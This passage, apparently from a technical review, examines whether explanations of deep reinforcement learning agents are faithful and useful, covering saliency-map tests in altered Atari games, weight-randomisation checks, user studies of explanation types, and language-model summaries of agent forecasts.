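For an ESP agent, rollouts can also separate a false forecast from a wrong weighting. Let p̂ be the predictions for an action, p the averages from the rollouts, and G the average discounted reward that the agent earned in them. The error in the Q-value then splits into two parts:

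C(p̂) − G = [ C(p̂) − C(p) ] + [ C(p) − G ]

The first bracket is the error that comes from the predictions, and the second is the error that remains when the combining function receives the true values. Suppose the delivery robot computes 10 times the deliveries minus 3 times the collisions, but it is now carrying the glassware, so each collision costs 10. Leaving out discounting, the figures for the left corridor might be:

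| | Deliveries | Collisions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's forecast | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Rollout averages, with the robot's weights | 1 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| Reward actually earned | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The Q-value is 9 too high. The false collision forecast accounts for 2.7 of this and the outdated weight for 6.3, so correcting only the forecast would leave most of the error. The split is less certain with a neural combining function, because the true averages may be unlike any input the function received in training.

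The result also depends on where the rollouts take place. The robot's forecast passes in a copy of the training environment but fails in a simulation that includes the trolley. The second test is the one that matters to the owner of the glassware. If no such simulation exists, people can still check the robot's logs for collisions in the corridors it chooses. To check its forecasts for the corridors it avoids, they would have to send the robot down those corridors.

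## Whether saliency maps hold up when the game is changed

An engineer can check a forecast by continuing the game and recording what happens. A saliency map makes no forecast, so testing it means first turning it into a claim that could be false, then changing something to see whether the claim holds. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how often researchers did this. They found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, in 11 of the 90 papers they searched. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

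Two of the three tested claims came from Annasamy and Sycara, who built the DQN with stored keys. Their pictures suggested that the agent had memorised where Pac-Man goes, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it knew from training. The agent ignored the pellet. In Space Invaders they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left, which no longer cleared the ships. The third claim came from Rupprecht and colleagues, who generated Seaquest screens that raised the Q-value of each action. Many of these screens showed an almost empty oxygen meter, whichever action's value was being raised. This suggested that the agent didn't know when to surface, and in further games it did die mainly of suffocation.

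Some of the other claims were hard to test. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that their DQN noticed a diver in Seaquest but "misunderstood" it "as an enemy". Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. That may be a little harsh, since one could replace the diver with an enemy and check whether the Q-values stay the same, but the claim doesn't specify any such test.

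### Moving the tunnel instead of blurring it

To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

Their main example comes from Breakout, where good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The saliency map shows only that the bricks are salient. The claim that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and so moves the paddle to send the ball there, is an inference that an experiment can contradict.

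The experiment has to change the game and not just the picture. An Atari game keeps its state in memory, including where the ball is and which bricks are gone, and draws each screen from that state. Most saliency methods alter the screen after the game has drawn it. The network then receives a picture that the game could never produce, and its output for such a picture may mean little. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games whose state researchers can edit, and let the game draw the new screen. They distinguish three kinds of change:

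| Kind of change | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise to pixels |
| Semantics-preserving | Different | Same | Mirroring the wall of bricks |
| Fat-hand | Different | Different | Teleporting the player |

A semantics-preserving change is a suitable test of the Breakout claim, because moving a tunnel doesn't change what it is. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, the saliency map should still mark the tunnel in its new place.

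### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims, using saliency maps based on gradients, blurred patches and masked objects. In Breakout, they slid the wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, and its and the ball's positions relative to the tunnel might have mattered, so they also moved both to the far left. The original pattern still didn't return. The tunnel's saliency depended on its position on the screen, so it was not evidence that the agent recognised tunnels in general.

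This doesn't show that the map was wrong. A network might have learned to respond to a tunnel in only one part of the wall, and a correct map would then fade when the tunnel moved. Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency of the moved tunnel, but not whether the agent still aimed at it.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could in principle use the score to look up how far along a memorised route it is. To test this, the researchers changed the displayed number in four ways and recorded the reward and the score's saliency over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 samples. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. For the masked-object maps, the results were:

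| Displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Changed to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 |

The changes damaged play to different degrees, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. Even the highest correlation, 0.274, accounts for only about 7.5 per cent of the variation. Some of that may come from the scoring, because after a death the researchers set the saliency to zero and kept the last reward. (Their text calls all but one of the correlations statistically insignificant, but by their own figures only the one for the fixed score is. With this much data, a correlation can be significant and still very weak.)

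The map did correctly show that the agent depended on the score, since changing only the displayed number made the agent play worse. But using the strength of the saliency to judge how the score affects play did not work.

The third claim was that the agent watches nearby enemies in order to avoid them. The researchers had the impression that enemies close to the player were more salient, but their measurements did not support it. Over 1,000 frames of masked-object maps, saliency rose with distance for some of the five enemies and fell for others. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations lay between −0.063 and 0.039, and none differed detectably from zero.

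Atrey and colleagues also report no correlation for the maps made by blurring, but the correlations they give for ordinary play range from −0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies, so closer enemies were somewhat more salient. After the researchers moved the enemies, only one kept a detectable correlation, of −0.126. This is arguably a better example of why interventions matter, because a pattern that held throughout ordinary play mostly disappeared under a direct test. But the enemy that still showed a correlation also had the largest sample, so distance may have a small effect.

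All these agents learned with A2C, which doesn't use Q-values. Atrey and colleagues call this choice arbitrary because they were testing a way of arguing, and a counterexample from any agent would be enough. Their specific findings may not hold for DQNs. In the Breakout experiments of Beylier and colleagues, DQNs relied on the bricks much more than A2C agents did, so a DQN's map might change quite differently when a wall is moved.

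### A wrong map or a wrong reading

An explanation based on a saliency map can fail because the map incorrectly shows what affects the output, or because people infer too much from a correct map. Pong provides a clear example of the second failure. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that scored well and had sensible-looking maps. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent kept playing, the agents could not even catch the ball.

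The game's built-in opponent always follows the ball, so its paddle is at nearly the same height as the ball. The agents had learned to place their own paddle by looking at the opponent's. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that the maps of such agents mark the ball and both paddles. Marking the opponent's paddle is correct, since it strongly affects the output, but a viewer will probably assume that the agent tracks the ball and watches the opponent to aim past it.

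Blüml and colleagues argue that only changing the game can expose a shortcut like this. They tested DQNs and other agents on about 30 altered versions of 17 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one, a chicken has to cross a road where the cars never move. Every kind of agent did significantly worse overall, whereas people who had practised the original games adapted easily. If agents rely on shortcuts this often, a saliency map that looks sensible is weak evidence that the agent's strategy is sound.

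Pong agents like these were trained with PPO, which also doesn't use Q-values, but a DQN's saliency maps are hard to interpret for the same reason. A map shows which pixels are important, but several strategies can depend on the same pixels.

### Scrambling the network

Checking whether the map itself is wrong requires comparing it with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map which explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and drew a new map each time.

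| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Slopes, Grad-CAM | The map changes substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes |
| Integrated gradients, slope × input | The map looks similar, but the signs are scrambled |

Guided backpropagation computes slopes but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained network. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label.

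The results are mildly encouraging for DQNs, because slopes, which Wang and colleagues used, and Grad-CAM, which Towers and colleagues used, did better than integrated gradients when shown as pictures. ESP uses integrated gradients, but it applies them to a list of named predictions and reports their signs and sizes as numbers, so there is no image structure to mislead the reader.

Passing the check proves little, because a method that turned the weights into an arbitrary pattern of dots would also pass, since the pattern would change whenever the weights did. Failing it may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain slopes and guided backpropagation marked that object, and the maps of trained networks looked clearly different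 from those of a random network.

### Five methods on four DQNs

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the randomisation check on actual DQNs. They trained one each for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods that alter the screen:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch at a time.
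- Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- SARFA keeps only the effects specific to the chosen action.
- RISE covers many random parts of the screen at once and averages the results.
- LIME divides the screen into segments, deletes combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the outputs.

On 1,000 states from each game, most of the maps changed as they should when the researchers randomised the weights. Noise Sensitivity was the main exception. Its maps depended little on the output layer, which computes the Q-values that determine the chosen action. Covering the patches in black instead of blurring them hardly helped. Measuring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of combining the changes for all the actions, solved most of the problem, so the fault was in the formula rather than the blur. LIME's maps also stayed similar by one measure,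 probably because the outlines of its segments don't move when the weights change.

In the second test, Huber and colleagues checked whether the pixels a map ranks highest affect the output. They covered the whole screen, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2 per cent of the screen), starting with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the output for the agent's original choice should recover early, which makes the area under the curve large. They ran the test with two outputs, the Q-value and the advantage, because a pixel can affect the value of a state without affecting the choice. They also tried two ways of covering the screen, black and random noise. The table gives the areas for SARFA and for maps that ranked the pixels at random, with the advantage as the output.

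| Game | SARFA, black | Random map, black | SARFA, noise | Random map, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA maps made with black patches did much better than a random ranking in every game when the test used a black cover, but worse than a random ranking in every game when it used noise. SARFA maps made with noise did well in the noise test for three of the games, but only about as well as random maps in the black test. The scores also varied widely from state to state.

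Such a map therefore shows what the network responds to when the screen is altered in a particular way. To find out what happens when the trolley disappears from the corridor, an engineer should remove it from the image and fill in the floor behind it, not replace it with a black square.

Huber and colleagues also confirmed on DQNs that different maps are needed to explain the value of a state and the choice of an action. With black covers, SARFA was best for the advantage in every game but Breakout, while Occlusion Sensitivity did well for the Q-value. None of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the displayed score, but maps from all the other methods regularly did. A researcher who looked at only one kind of map could reach the wrong conclusion about whether the score matters.

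There is still no agreed way to run such tests. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the result depends on choices such as the size of the altered regions and what replaces them.

### A game machine with known wiring

These tests are indirect because nobody knows the correct saliency map for a trained DQN. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) want to test explanation methods on a system that is complicated but completely known. They chose the Atari 2600 console and rebuilt it in software in two programming languages. On all 64 games they tried, both versions matched an established emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel.

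The idea follows a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to the processor on which the Atari's is based. The methods produced plausible structure but did not show how the chip is organised.

A console works in discrete steps, so slopes through it are usually zero or undefined. Maier and colleagues therefore pair each discrete value ("hard") with a smooth approximation ("soft"), and combine them like this:

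output = soft + stop( hard − soft )

When the game runs, the two soft terms cancel and leave the exact hard value, so the game runs exactly as it did on the original console. The program treats everything inside stop( ) as a constant when it computes slopes, so it substitutes the slope of the soft value for that of the hard value.

In their demonstration, the researchers traced how the joystick affects the screen in Space Invaders. Pushing right moves the player's cannon, but the cannon's column is a whole number, so a very small push doesn't change it. The ordinary slope is therefore zero everywhere, and a saliency map based on it would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect. They then used a sampler that can place the cannon between columns. At position 40.3, for example, it would draw 70 per cent of the cannon at column 40 and 30 per cent at column 41, so a small push changes the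 screen slightly.

| Measurement | Ordinary slope | With the sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect of "right" that falls on the cannon | None | 100% |
| Effect of right and left on moving the cannon right | 0 and 0 | +35.7 and −35.7 |
| Effect of up and down | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Unlike the ordinary slope, the sampler recovered the truth. But the researchers knew exactly where the slope was lost and added the sampler there, which requires already understanding the system. They explained the game machine, not an agent playing on it, and they state that the system is not yet a benchmark for explanation methods. They did not test Grad-CAM, SARFA or blurring.

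The cue that Greydanus and colleagues planted at the top of the screen is still the closest thing to a known answer for testing saliency maps of an agent. Researchers could use the console to design harder tests of this kind, because they can trace exactly which bytes of memory produce which pixels. The demonstration is also a reason to be cautious about slope-based maps of DQNs. Many units in these networks output zero over part of their range, so a slope of zero doesn't prove that a larger change would have no effect.

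### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Researchers usually defend saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to test. Atrey and colleagues accept this use, calling the maps an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Some of the claims in their survey had already been presented as hypotheses. Zahavy and colleagues, for instance, proposed an experiment to check whether their DQN depended on the score.

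Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to make an untested guess that turned out to be useful. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map marked little besides the agent's own paddle, and not even the ball. After the agent played the shot, the map marked almost only the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, but did not test it against another. The later experiments with hidden and altered opponents showed that other Pong agents do depend heavily on the opponent, although by a different mechanism.

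Beylier and colleagues accept that saliency alone can't establish that an agent uses what the map marks, so they made testing part of their method. Besides the Breakout experiment, they made three versions of Pong: one with a single ball, one with a second, worthless ball, and one with a second ball that earned a reward when hit. The A2C agents they trained with the worthless ball still gave it some saliency, which suggested that it might distract them. They then ran 100 trials for each of 20 agents per version, in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents usually went for the ball with more saliency, and those trained with the worthless ball sometimes went for it. Swapping the balls' colours made no difference, so the agents were not just choosing a colour.

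Another of their experiments is less conclusive. A simulated arm had to press the right one of four buttons, and the saliency suggested that it relied more on sensing its joints than on seeing the buttons. The researchers suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved. The buttons had more saliency for these agents, as one would expect if the suspicion were correct, but the agents also performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 instead of 76.4. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested the suspicion more directly.

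This defence is convincing for engineers who can run the experiment, but it doesn't help someone who sees a saliency map beside a robot's decision and can't test it.

### Have predictions faced tests this hard?

A DQN's own predictions have, and they did badly. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt Amidar so that they could change its state. They then compared a DQN's estimate of a state's value with the reward it went on to earn:

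error = estimated value − value actually obtained

They tested states from the agent's own play, states that people or other agents had reached, and states that could never occur in training. To create the last kind, they removed or shifted enemies, added a line to the grid, filled in some lines before the start, or started the player somewhere else.

In ordinary play, the agent's estimates of value had small errors and were too high about as often as too low. In the other states, the agent always overestimated the value, although it used double Q-learning, which is meant to reduce overestimation. Filling in a single line, which brings the player closer to finishing the level, could cut the reward to about a tenth. With filled lines or a new starting point, the agent mostly stood still and often ended the game without completing a line. Agents trained on these situations earned 77 and 90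 per cent of the usual reward, so the situations were not much harder in themselves. Starting each training game with 50 random moves improved play in all the altered conditions but did not remove the weakness.

These tests concern whole values, but the parts shown in a reward decomposition or a TRD list have to add up to the whole, so at least some of them must be wrong when it is. In an altered game, such an agent could stand still and give an explanation that is faithful to its network but full of rewards that never arrive. The tests also suggest that, if small changes to a game can disrupt an agent this much, the changed saliency of the moved tunnel in the Breakout experiment may accurately reflect a change in what the network computes.

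*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tested more detailed predictions. Its five agents all played Pong about as well as their published versions, and each learned a world model, a network that predicts the next screen. The researchers froze each world model and let an outside player use it as if it were the game. They found clear weaknesses in how the ball moved, bounced and stayed visible, so a high score does not guarantee that an agent's predicted future is accurate. However, these agents are not DQNs, and the outside player may have led the models into situations that the agents themselves would avoid.

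There have been fewer tests of this kind for explanations that show the parts of a prediction. Lin and colleagues mirrored the state in CartPole and gave their Tug of War agent a new opponent, and both changes exposed bad decisions. Keane and colleagues changed the weight on a forecast of lying, and the agent's behaviour changed to match. The main published experiments on TRD, belief maps and EFOs used the same games for training and testing.

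The randomisation check would also be easy to adapt. If an engineer scrambled the output layer of a TRD or reward-decomposition agent, the explanation would change, because that layer produces its parts. Scrambling an ESP agent's combining function would change the shares but not the predictions, so a user who looked only at the predictions would not notice. A deep belief map would not change, because it comes from a separate network. It would fail Adebayo and colleagues' test as clearly as guided backpropagation did, although it could still correctly record what the agent expected before the scrambling.

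Changing the game would test the content of the predictions. In Seaquest, for example, one could remove a shark the agent is about to shoot and check whether the matching peak in the agent's TRD forecast disappears.

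## Which explanations help people understand and predict the agent

People may learn nothing from a faithful explanation, or be convinced by an unfaithful one. Tests that scramble the network or change the game don't detect either problem, so researchers also need to test people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

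Their own study shows why asking people whether an explanation helped isn't enough. They trained four DQNs to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people a screen with an explanation of one agent's behaviour and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

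| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| TRD forecast, as a chart with a written summary | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the agent's next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The sentence naming the next move hardly helped people identify the goal, yet they rated their understanding almost as highly with it as with the video. Only 21 per cent of their very confident answers were correct after reading the sentence, compared with 60 per cent after watching the video. Confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy only with the video. People gave the lowest rating to the TRD forecast, although a TRD agent chooses its moves by adding up such numbers.

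This weakens the evidence from an earlier survey by Towers, in which 26 students rated explanations of Atari agents. The students gave two kinds of saliency map an average of 2.5 out of 5 and three kinds of video between 3.3 and 4.0. One statement they rated was that they could predict the agent's next action, but nobody tested whether they could.

In three other studies, researchers asked questions whose answers they could score. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues compared saliency maps with reward bars, which show an agent's forecast for each type of reward. The other two studies used behaviour summaries, which show a few moments from an agent's play. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm picks moments where the Q-values of the available actions differ most, because the choice matters most there. Septon, Huber and colleagues combined these summaries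 with reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) combined them with saliency maps in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*.

| Study | People | Game | Groups | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 | Simplified strategy game | No explanation, maps, bars, or both | Predict the next attack; describe how the agent decides |
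| Septon and colleagues | 127 and 159 | Highway driving; Pac-Man | HIGHLIGHTS or random moments, each with or without bars | Say which rewards the agent prioritises |
| Huber and colleagues | 134 | Pac-Man | HIGHLIGHTS or random clips, each with or without maps | Pick the objects that matter; describe the strategy; choose the better player |

### Predicting the next move

In the strategy game, the agent made 14 decisions, each time choosing one of four objects to attack. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. At each decision, the participants, who had no training in AI, first predicted the attack. They then saw what the agent did, along with their group's explanation. Their predictions therefore tested what they had learned from earlier explanations. If they had seen the reward bars first, they could have added them up to find the agent's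 choice.

None of the explanations gave a consistent advantage, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. At four decisions, at least 75 per cent of the people without an explanation were right. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. Everyone who had seen only reward bars got one of these two wrong. The agent's own health was decisive in that decision, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the saliency maps to see how much it mattered.

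At three decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. At one of these, the simple rule that the agent attacks the enemy with the lowest health gave the right answer. People with both explanations had to consider bars for six types of reward and maps for five kinds of change, such as removing a tank or altering an object's health, and some tried to account for all of it. At every decision, the extra time they took exceeded the sum of the extra times for bars alone and maps alone. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

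According to Huber and colleagues, the study that Iyer and colleagues ran on their object maps also found no clear advantage in predicting actions.

### Describing how the agent decides

At the end of the session, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe the agent's method and marked the answers against a list of correct ideas. People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps did significantly better than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone significantly improved the answers. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who had not (p = 0.012), while the difference for saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

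The effects were modest. The test statistics imply that seeing reward bars accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores, and seeing saliency maps for about 2 per cent. Seeing both rather than neither accounts for about 12 per cent. The study reports no direct test of bars against maps, so it doesn't establish that bars are better.

The group that described the agent best also predicted worst at three decisions. These results are compatible because a person can know that the agent adds up expected gains and losses without being able to calculate the total for a new map in eight minutes.

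People may also learn different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. About half of all participants saw each explanation, so the first result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could easily be.

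Huber and colleagues found a similar, equally uncertain benefit from saliency maps. Adding them to HIGHLIGHTS summaries raised the average score for written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. But fewer than one in three of the participants' justifications for their answers mentioned the maps.

### Working out what the agent is after

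The best evidence for reward decomposition comes from Septon and colleagues. They trained driving and Pac-Man agents with different priorities. One driver, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw eight moments from each driver's behaviour, or five from each Pac-Man agent's, and judged which reward in each pair the agent prioritised.

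Reward bars significantly improved these judgements in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only people who had no bars, and only in Pac-Man. Combining the two was no better overall than bars alone, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For the fast driver, success rates were 55 per cent with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 44 per cent with bars and random moments, and 18 to 26 per cent without bars. The uncertainty ranges for the first two rates overlap considerably.

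The task suits reward bars unusually well, as the researchers acknowledge, because participants must rank the quantities that the bars display. The Pac-Man answers were also partly based on the same numbers as the bars, so a participant could score well by copying them. The maze contains so many ordinary pills that an agent may pursue them above all even if each one is worth little. The researchers therefore couldn't take the right answers from the reward settings, and instead judged each agent's preferences from its actions and Q-values. In the driving study, the reward settings provided an independent answer.

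These agents also used HRA, whose parts help determine the agent's choice but can be inaccurate. The bars could therefore show an agent's priorities, but the experiment did not test whether the agents received the predicted rewards.

The groups with bars saw still pictures, while the groups without them saw short videos. A video shows more of what the agent does, which should have helped the groups without bars, but a still picture is easier to study. No group saw bars with video, so the size of the bars' own effect is unclear.

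Knowing when rewards will arrive helped people less than knowing their type. In the experiment by Towers and colleagues, about half of the answers based on the TRD forecast were right for the agent that was trying to lose a life, compared with only about 30 per cent for the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify its goal from the sign.

The forecasts should have helped people tell those three goals apart. According to Towers, the agent that aimed to survive earned half a point at every step, the one that ate dots earned a point every two or three steps, and the one that pursued pills and ghosts earned a point every 20 to 30 steps. Most people didn't connect these patterns with the goals. Experience with AI didn't appear to help, since the 39 participants who had some did slightly worse across all the explanations than the 61 who had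 none.

SARFA's maps had helped chess players find the right move, but they did not help people identify agents' goals. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people misread a map when what they expect to matter for a goal differs from what affects the network's decisions. Different goals can also make the same object important. A ghost matters whether the agent earns points for eating it, must avoid it, or does best by running into it.

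The video was the most successful explanation in this study, but it belongs to neither of the two families. It shows what the agent did in a similar situation, without any claim about the computation behind it. Even so, people watching the dot-eater more often thought it was after pills and ghosts (46 answers) than dots (41). Towers developed both the video method and TRD. The study did not include reward bars.

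### Choosing the better player

Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent may only need to know that it chooses well, not how it chooses. Huber and colleagues tested this with three DQNs: one trained on the ordinary score, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play for them. In a separate task, they picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing points for wrong ones.

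| What people saw | Chose the better player | Average score for picking objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Random clips alone were nearly useless, since guessing between the two agents would be right 50 per cent of the time. Clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS helped significantly (p = 0.014), which agrees with two earlier experiments by the method's inventors, with 88 people in all. Adding saliency maps to the HIGHLIGHTS clips made almost no difference. Their apparent benefit with random clips was again uncertain (p = 0.062).

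In the object task, people who saw random clips with maps scored lower than those who saw the clips alone. The researchers tested only whether maps improved the score and got a p-value of 0.965. The same test in the other direction would give about 0.035, so the maps may have misled people. A new experiment would have to confirm this.

The saliency maps appeared on moving video, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The agent makes a decision only every fourth frame, so the researchers blended each map into the next to reduce flicker. Septon and colleagues later chose still pictures for their reward bars, partly because details are hard to see in a video. The two studies differed in their formats and questions, so we can't conclude from them that reward bars work and saliency maps don't. Only Anderson and colleagues tested both explanations in the same experiment.

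### Noticing that something is wrong

Engineers usually want an explanation to help them find a fault. None of these studies tested whether people could work out what was wrong with a faulty agent, but two come close.

The strategy-game agent had a fault that Anderson and colleagues had not planned. It learned with Sarsa, so its forecasts included the random attacks it made while exploring. Even when it was about to attack an enemy, it often predicted heavy penalties for hitting its friends, although after training it never seemed to do so if it had another option. Eight participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen reward bars. The bars made a false forecast visible to people with no training in AI, which is a real strength of the method. But roughly 60 people had seen them, so about seven in eight didn't mention the fault. (They had not been asked to look for one.)

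The other case is the Ms. Pac-Man agent that was trying to lose a life. An explanation that helps with debugging should make such behaviour obvious. With the SARFA map, only 16 of about 100 answers identified the goal, and 37 said the agent was eating dots. With the video, 45 were right. With the TRD forecast, 51 were right, although it was far behind the video for the other goals. Even people who find the rest of the chart confusing can apparently understand a short row of negative rewards.

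The studies covered a narrow range of people and games, which limits how far their findings apply. The participants were students or online workers who spent 15 minutes to two hours with agents they had never seen, while an engineer might study one agent for months. Three of the four studies used versions of Pac-Man, where people can recognise many goals just by watching, which favours videos and summaries. The strategy game offered only four targets at a time, so its reward bars were much easier to compare than they would be for an agent with thousands of actions.

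### When a language model writes the explanation

If people can't read a chart of forecasts, putting it into words may help. Towers gave TRD forecasts to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and asked for a one-sentence summary. The first of his three prompts contained only the numbers and what they meant, the second added the rules of the game, and the third also included the screen.

For one Breakout screen, the highest forecast was a 0.27 probability of breaking a brick in three steps. The model that knew the rules wrote that the agent was likely to do this, "with a high level of confidence", although the prompt had told it to treat the numbers as probabilities.

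For a Space Invaders screen, the summaries from the three prompts disagreed on when the same peak of 0.8 would come: after two steps, in three steps, or in the next step. The summary based on the numbers alone also mentioned a steady forecast of about 0.02 to 0.03 for later steps, which the other two left out. The prompts had told the model to ignore values close to zero as noise. Over 30 steps, these values would add up to between 0.6 and 0.9 before discounting, about as much as the peak.

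A written summary can misdescribe a faithful forecast, and the people who most need the summary are the least able to check it against the chart. We don't know whether the summaries helped or hurt in the goal experiment, because nobody saw the chart without one.

*TalkToAgent* uses language models for more tasks. A user types a question about an agent that controls the water levels in a set of tanks, and one model chooses the method of explanation. GPT-4.1 chose the right kind for about 97 per cent of 90 test questions. Other models rewrite the reward code, check it and help to correct errors. Another model explains the charts of simulated rewards in words.

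Errors can therefore enter at several stages, but the checking model examines only the code, not the final explanation. For example, the explanation *TalkToAgent* gives for one simulated chart is that the agent first concentrated on one tank and later on both. The simulation shows the order in which the water levels improved, but not that the agent gave one tank priority.

The model that writes the explanation also receives a description of the tanks and an instruction to relate the results to how they work. This makes the text more useful to a plant operator. But the model can then easily present a correct account of how the tanks work as if it were the agent's reason, much like explaining the delivery robot's left turn by the shorter way to the lift. The researchers judged example explanations themselves and did not test them on users.

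To check the wording, one could shuffle the forecasts before giving them to the language model, a test similar to the one Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps. If the explanation hardly changes, it is based on the description of the tanks, not on the agent.
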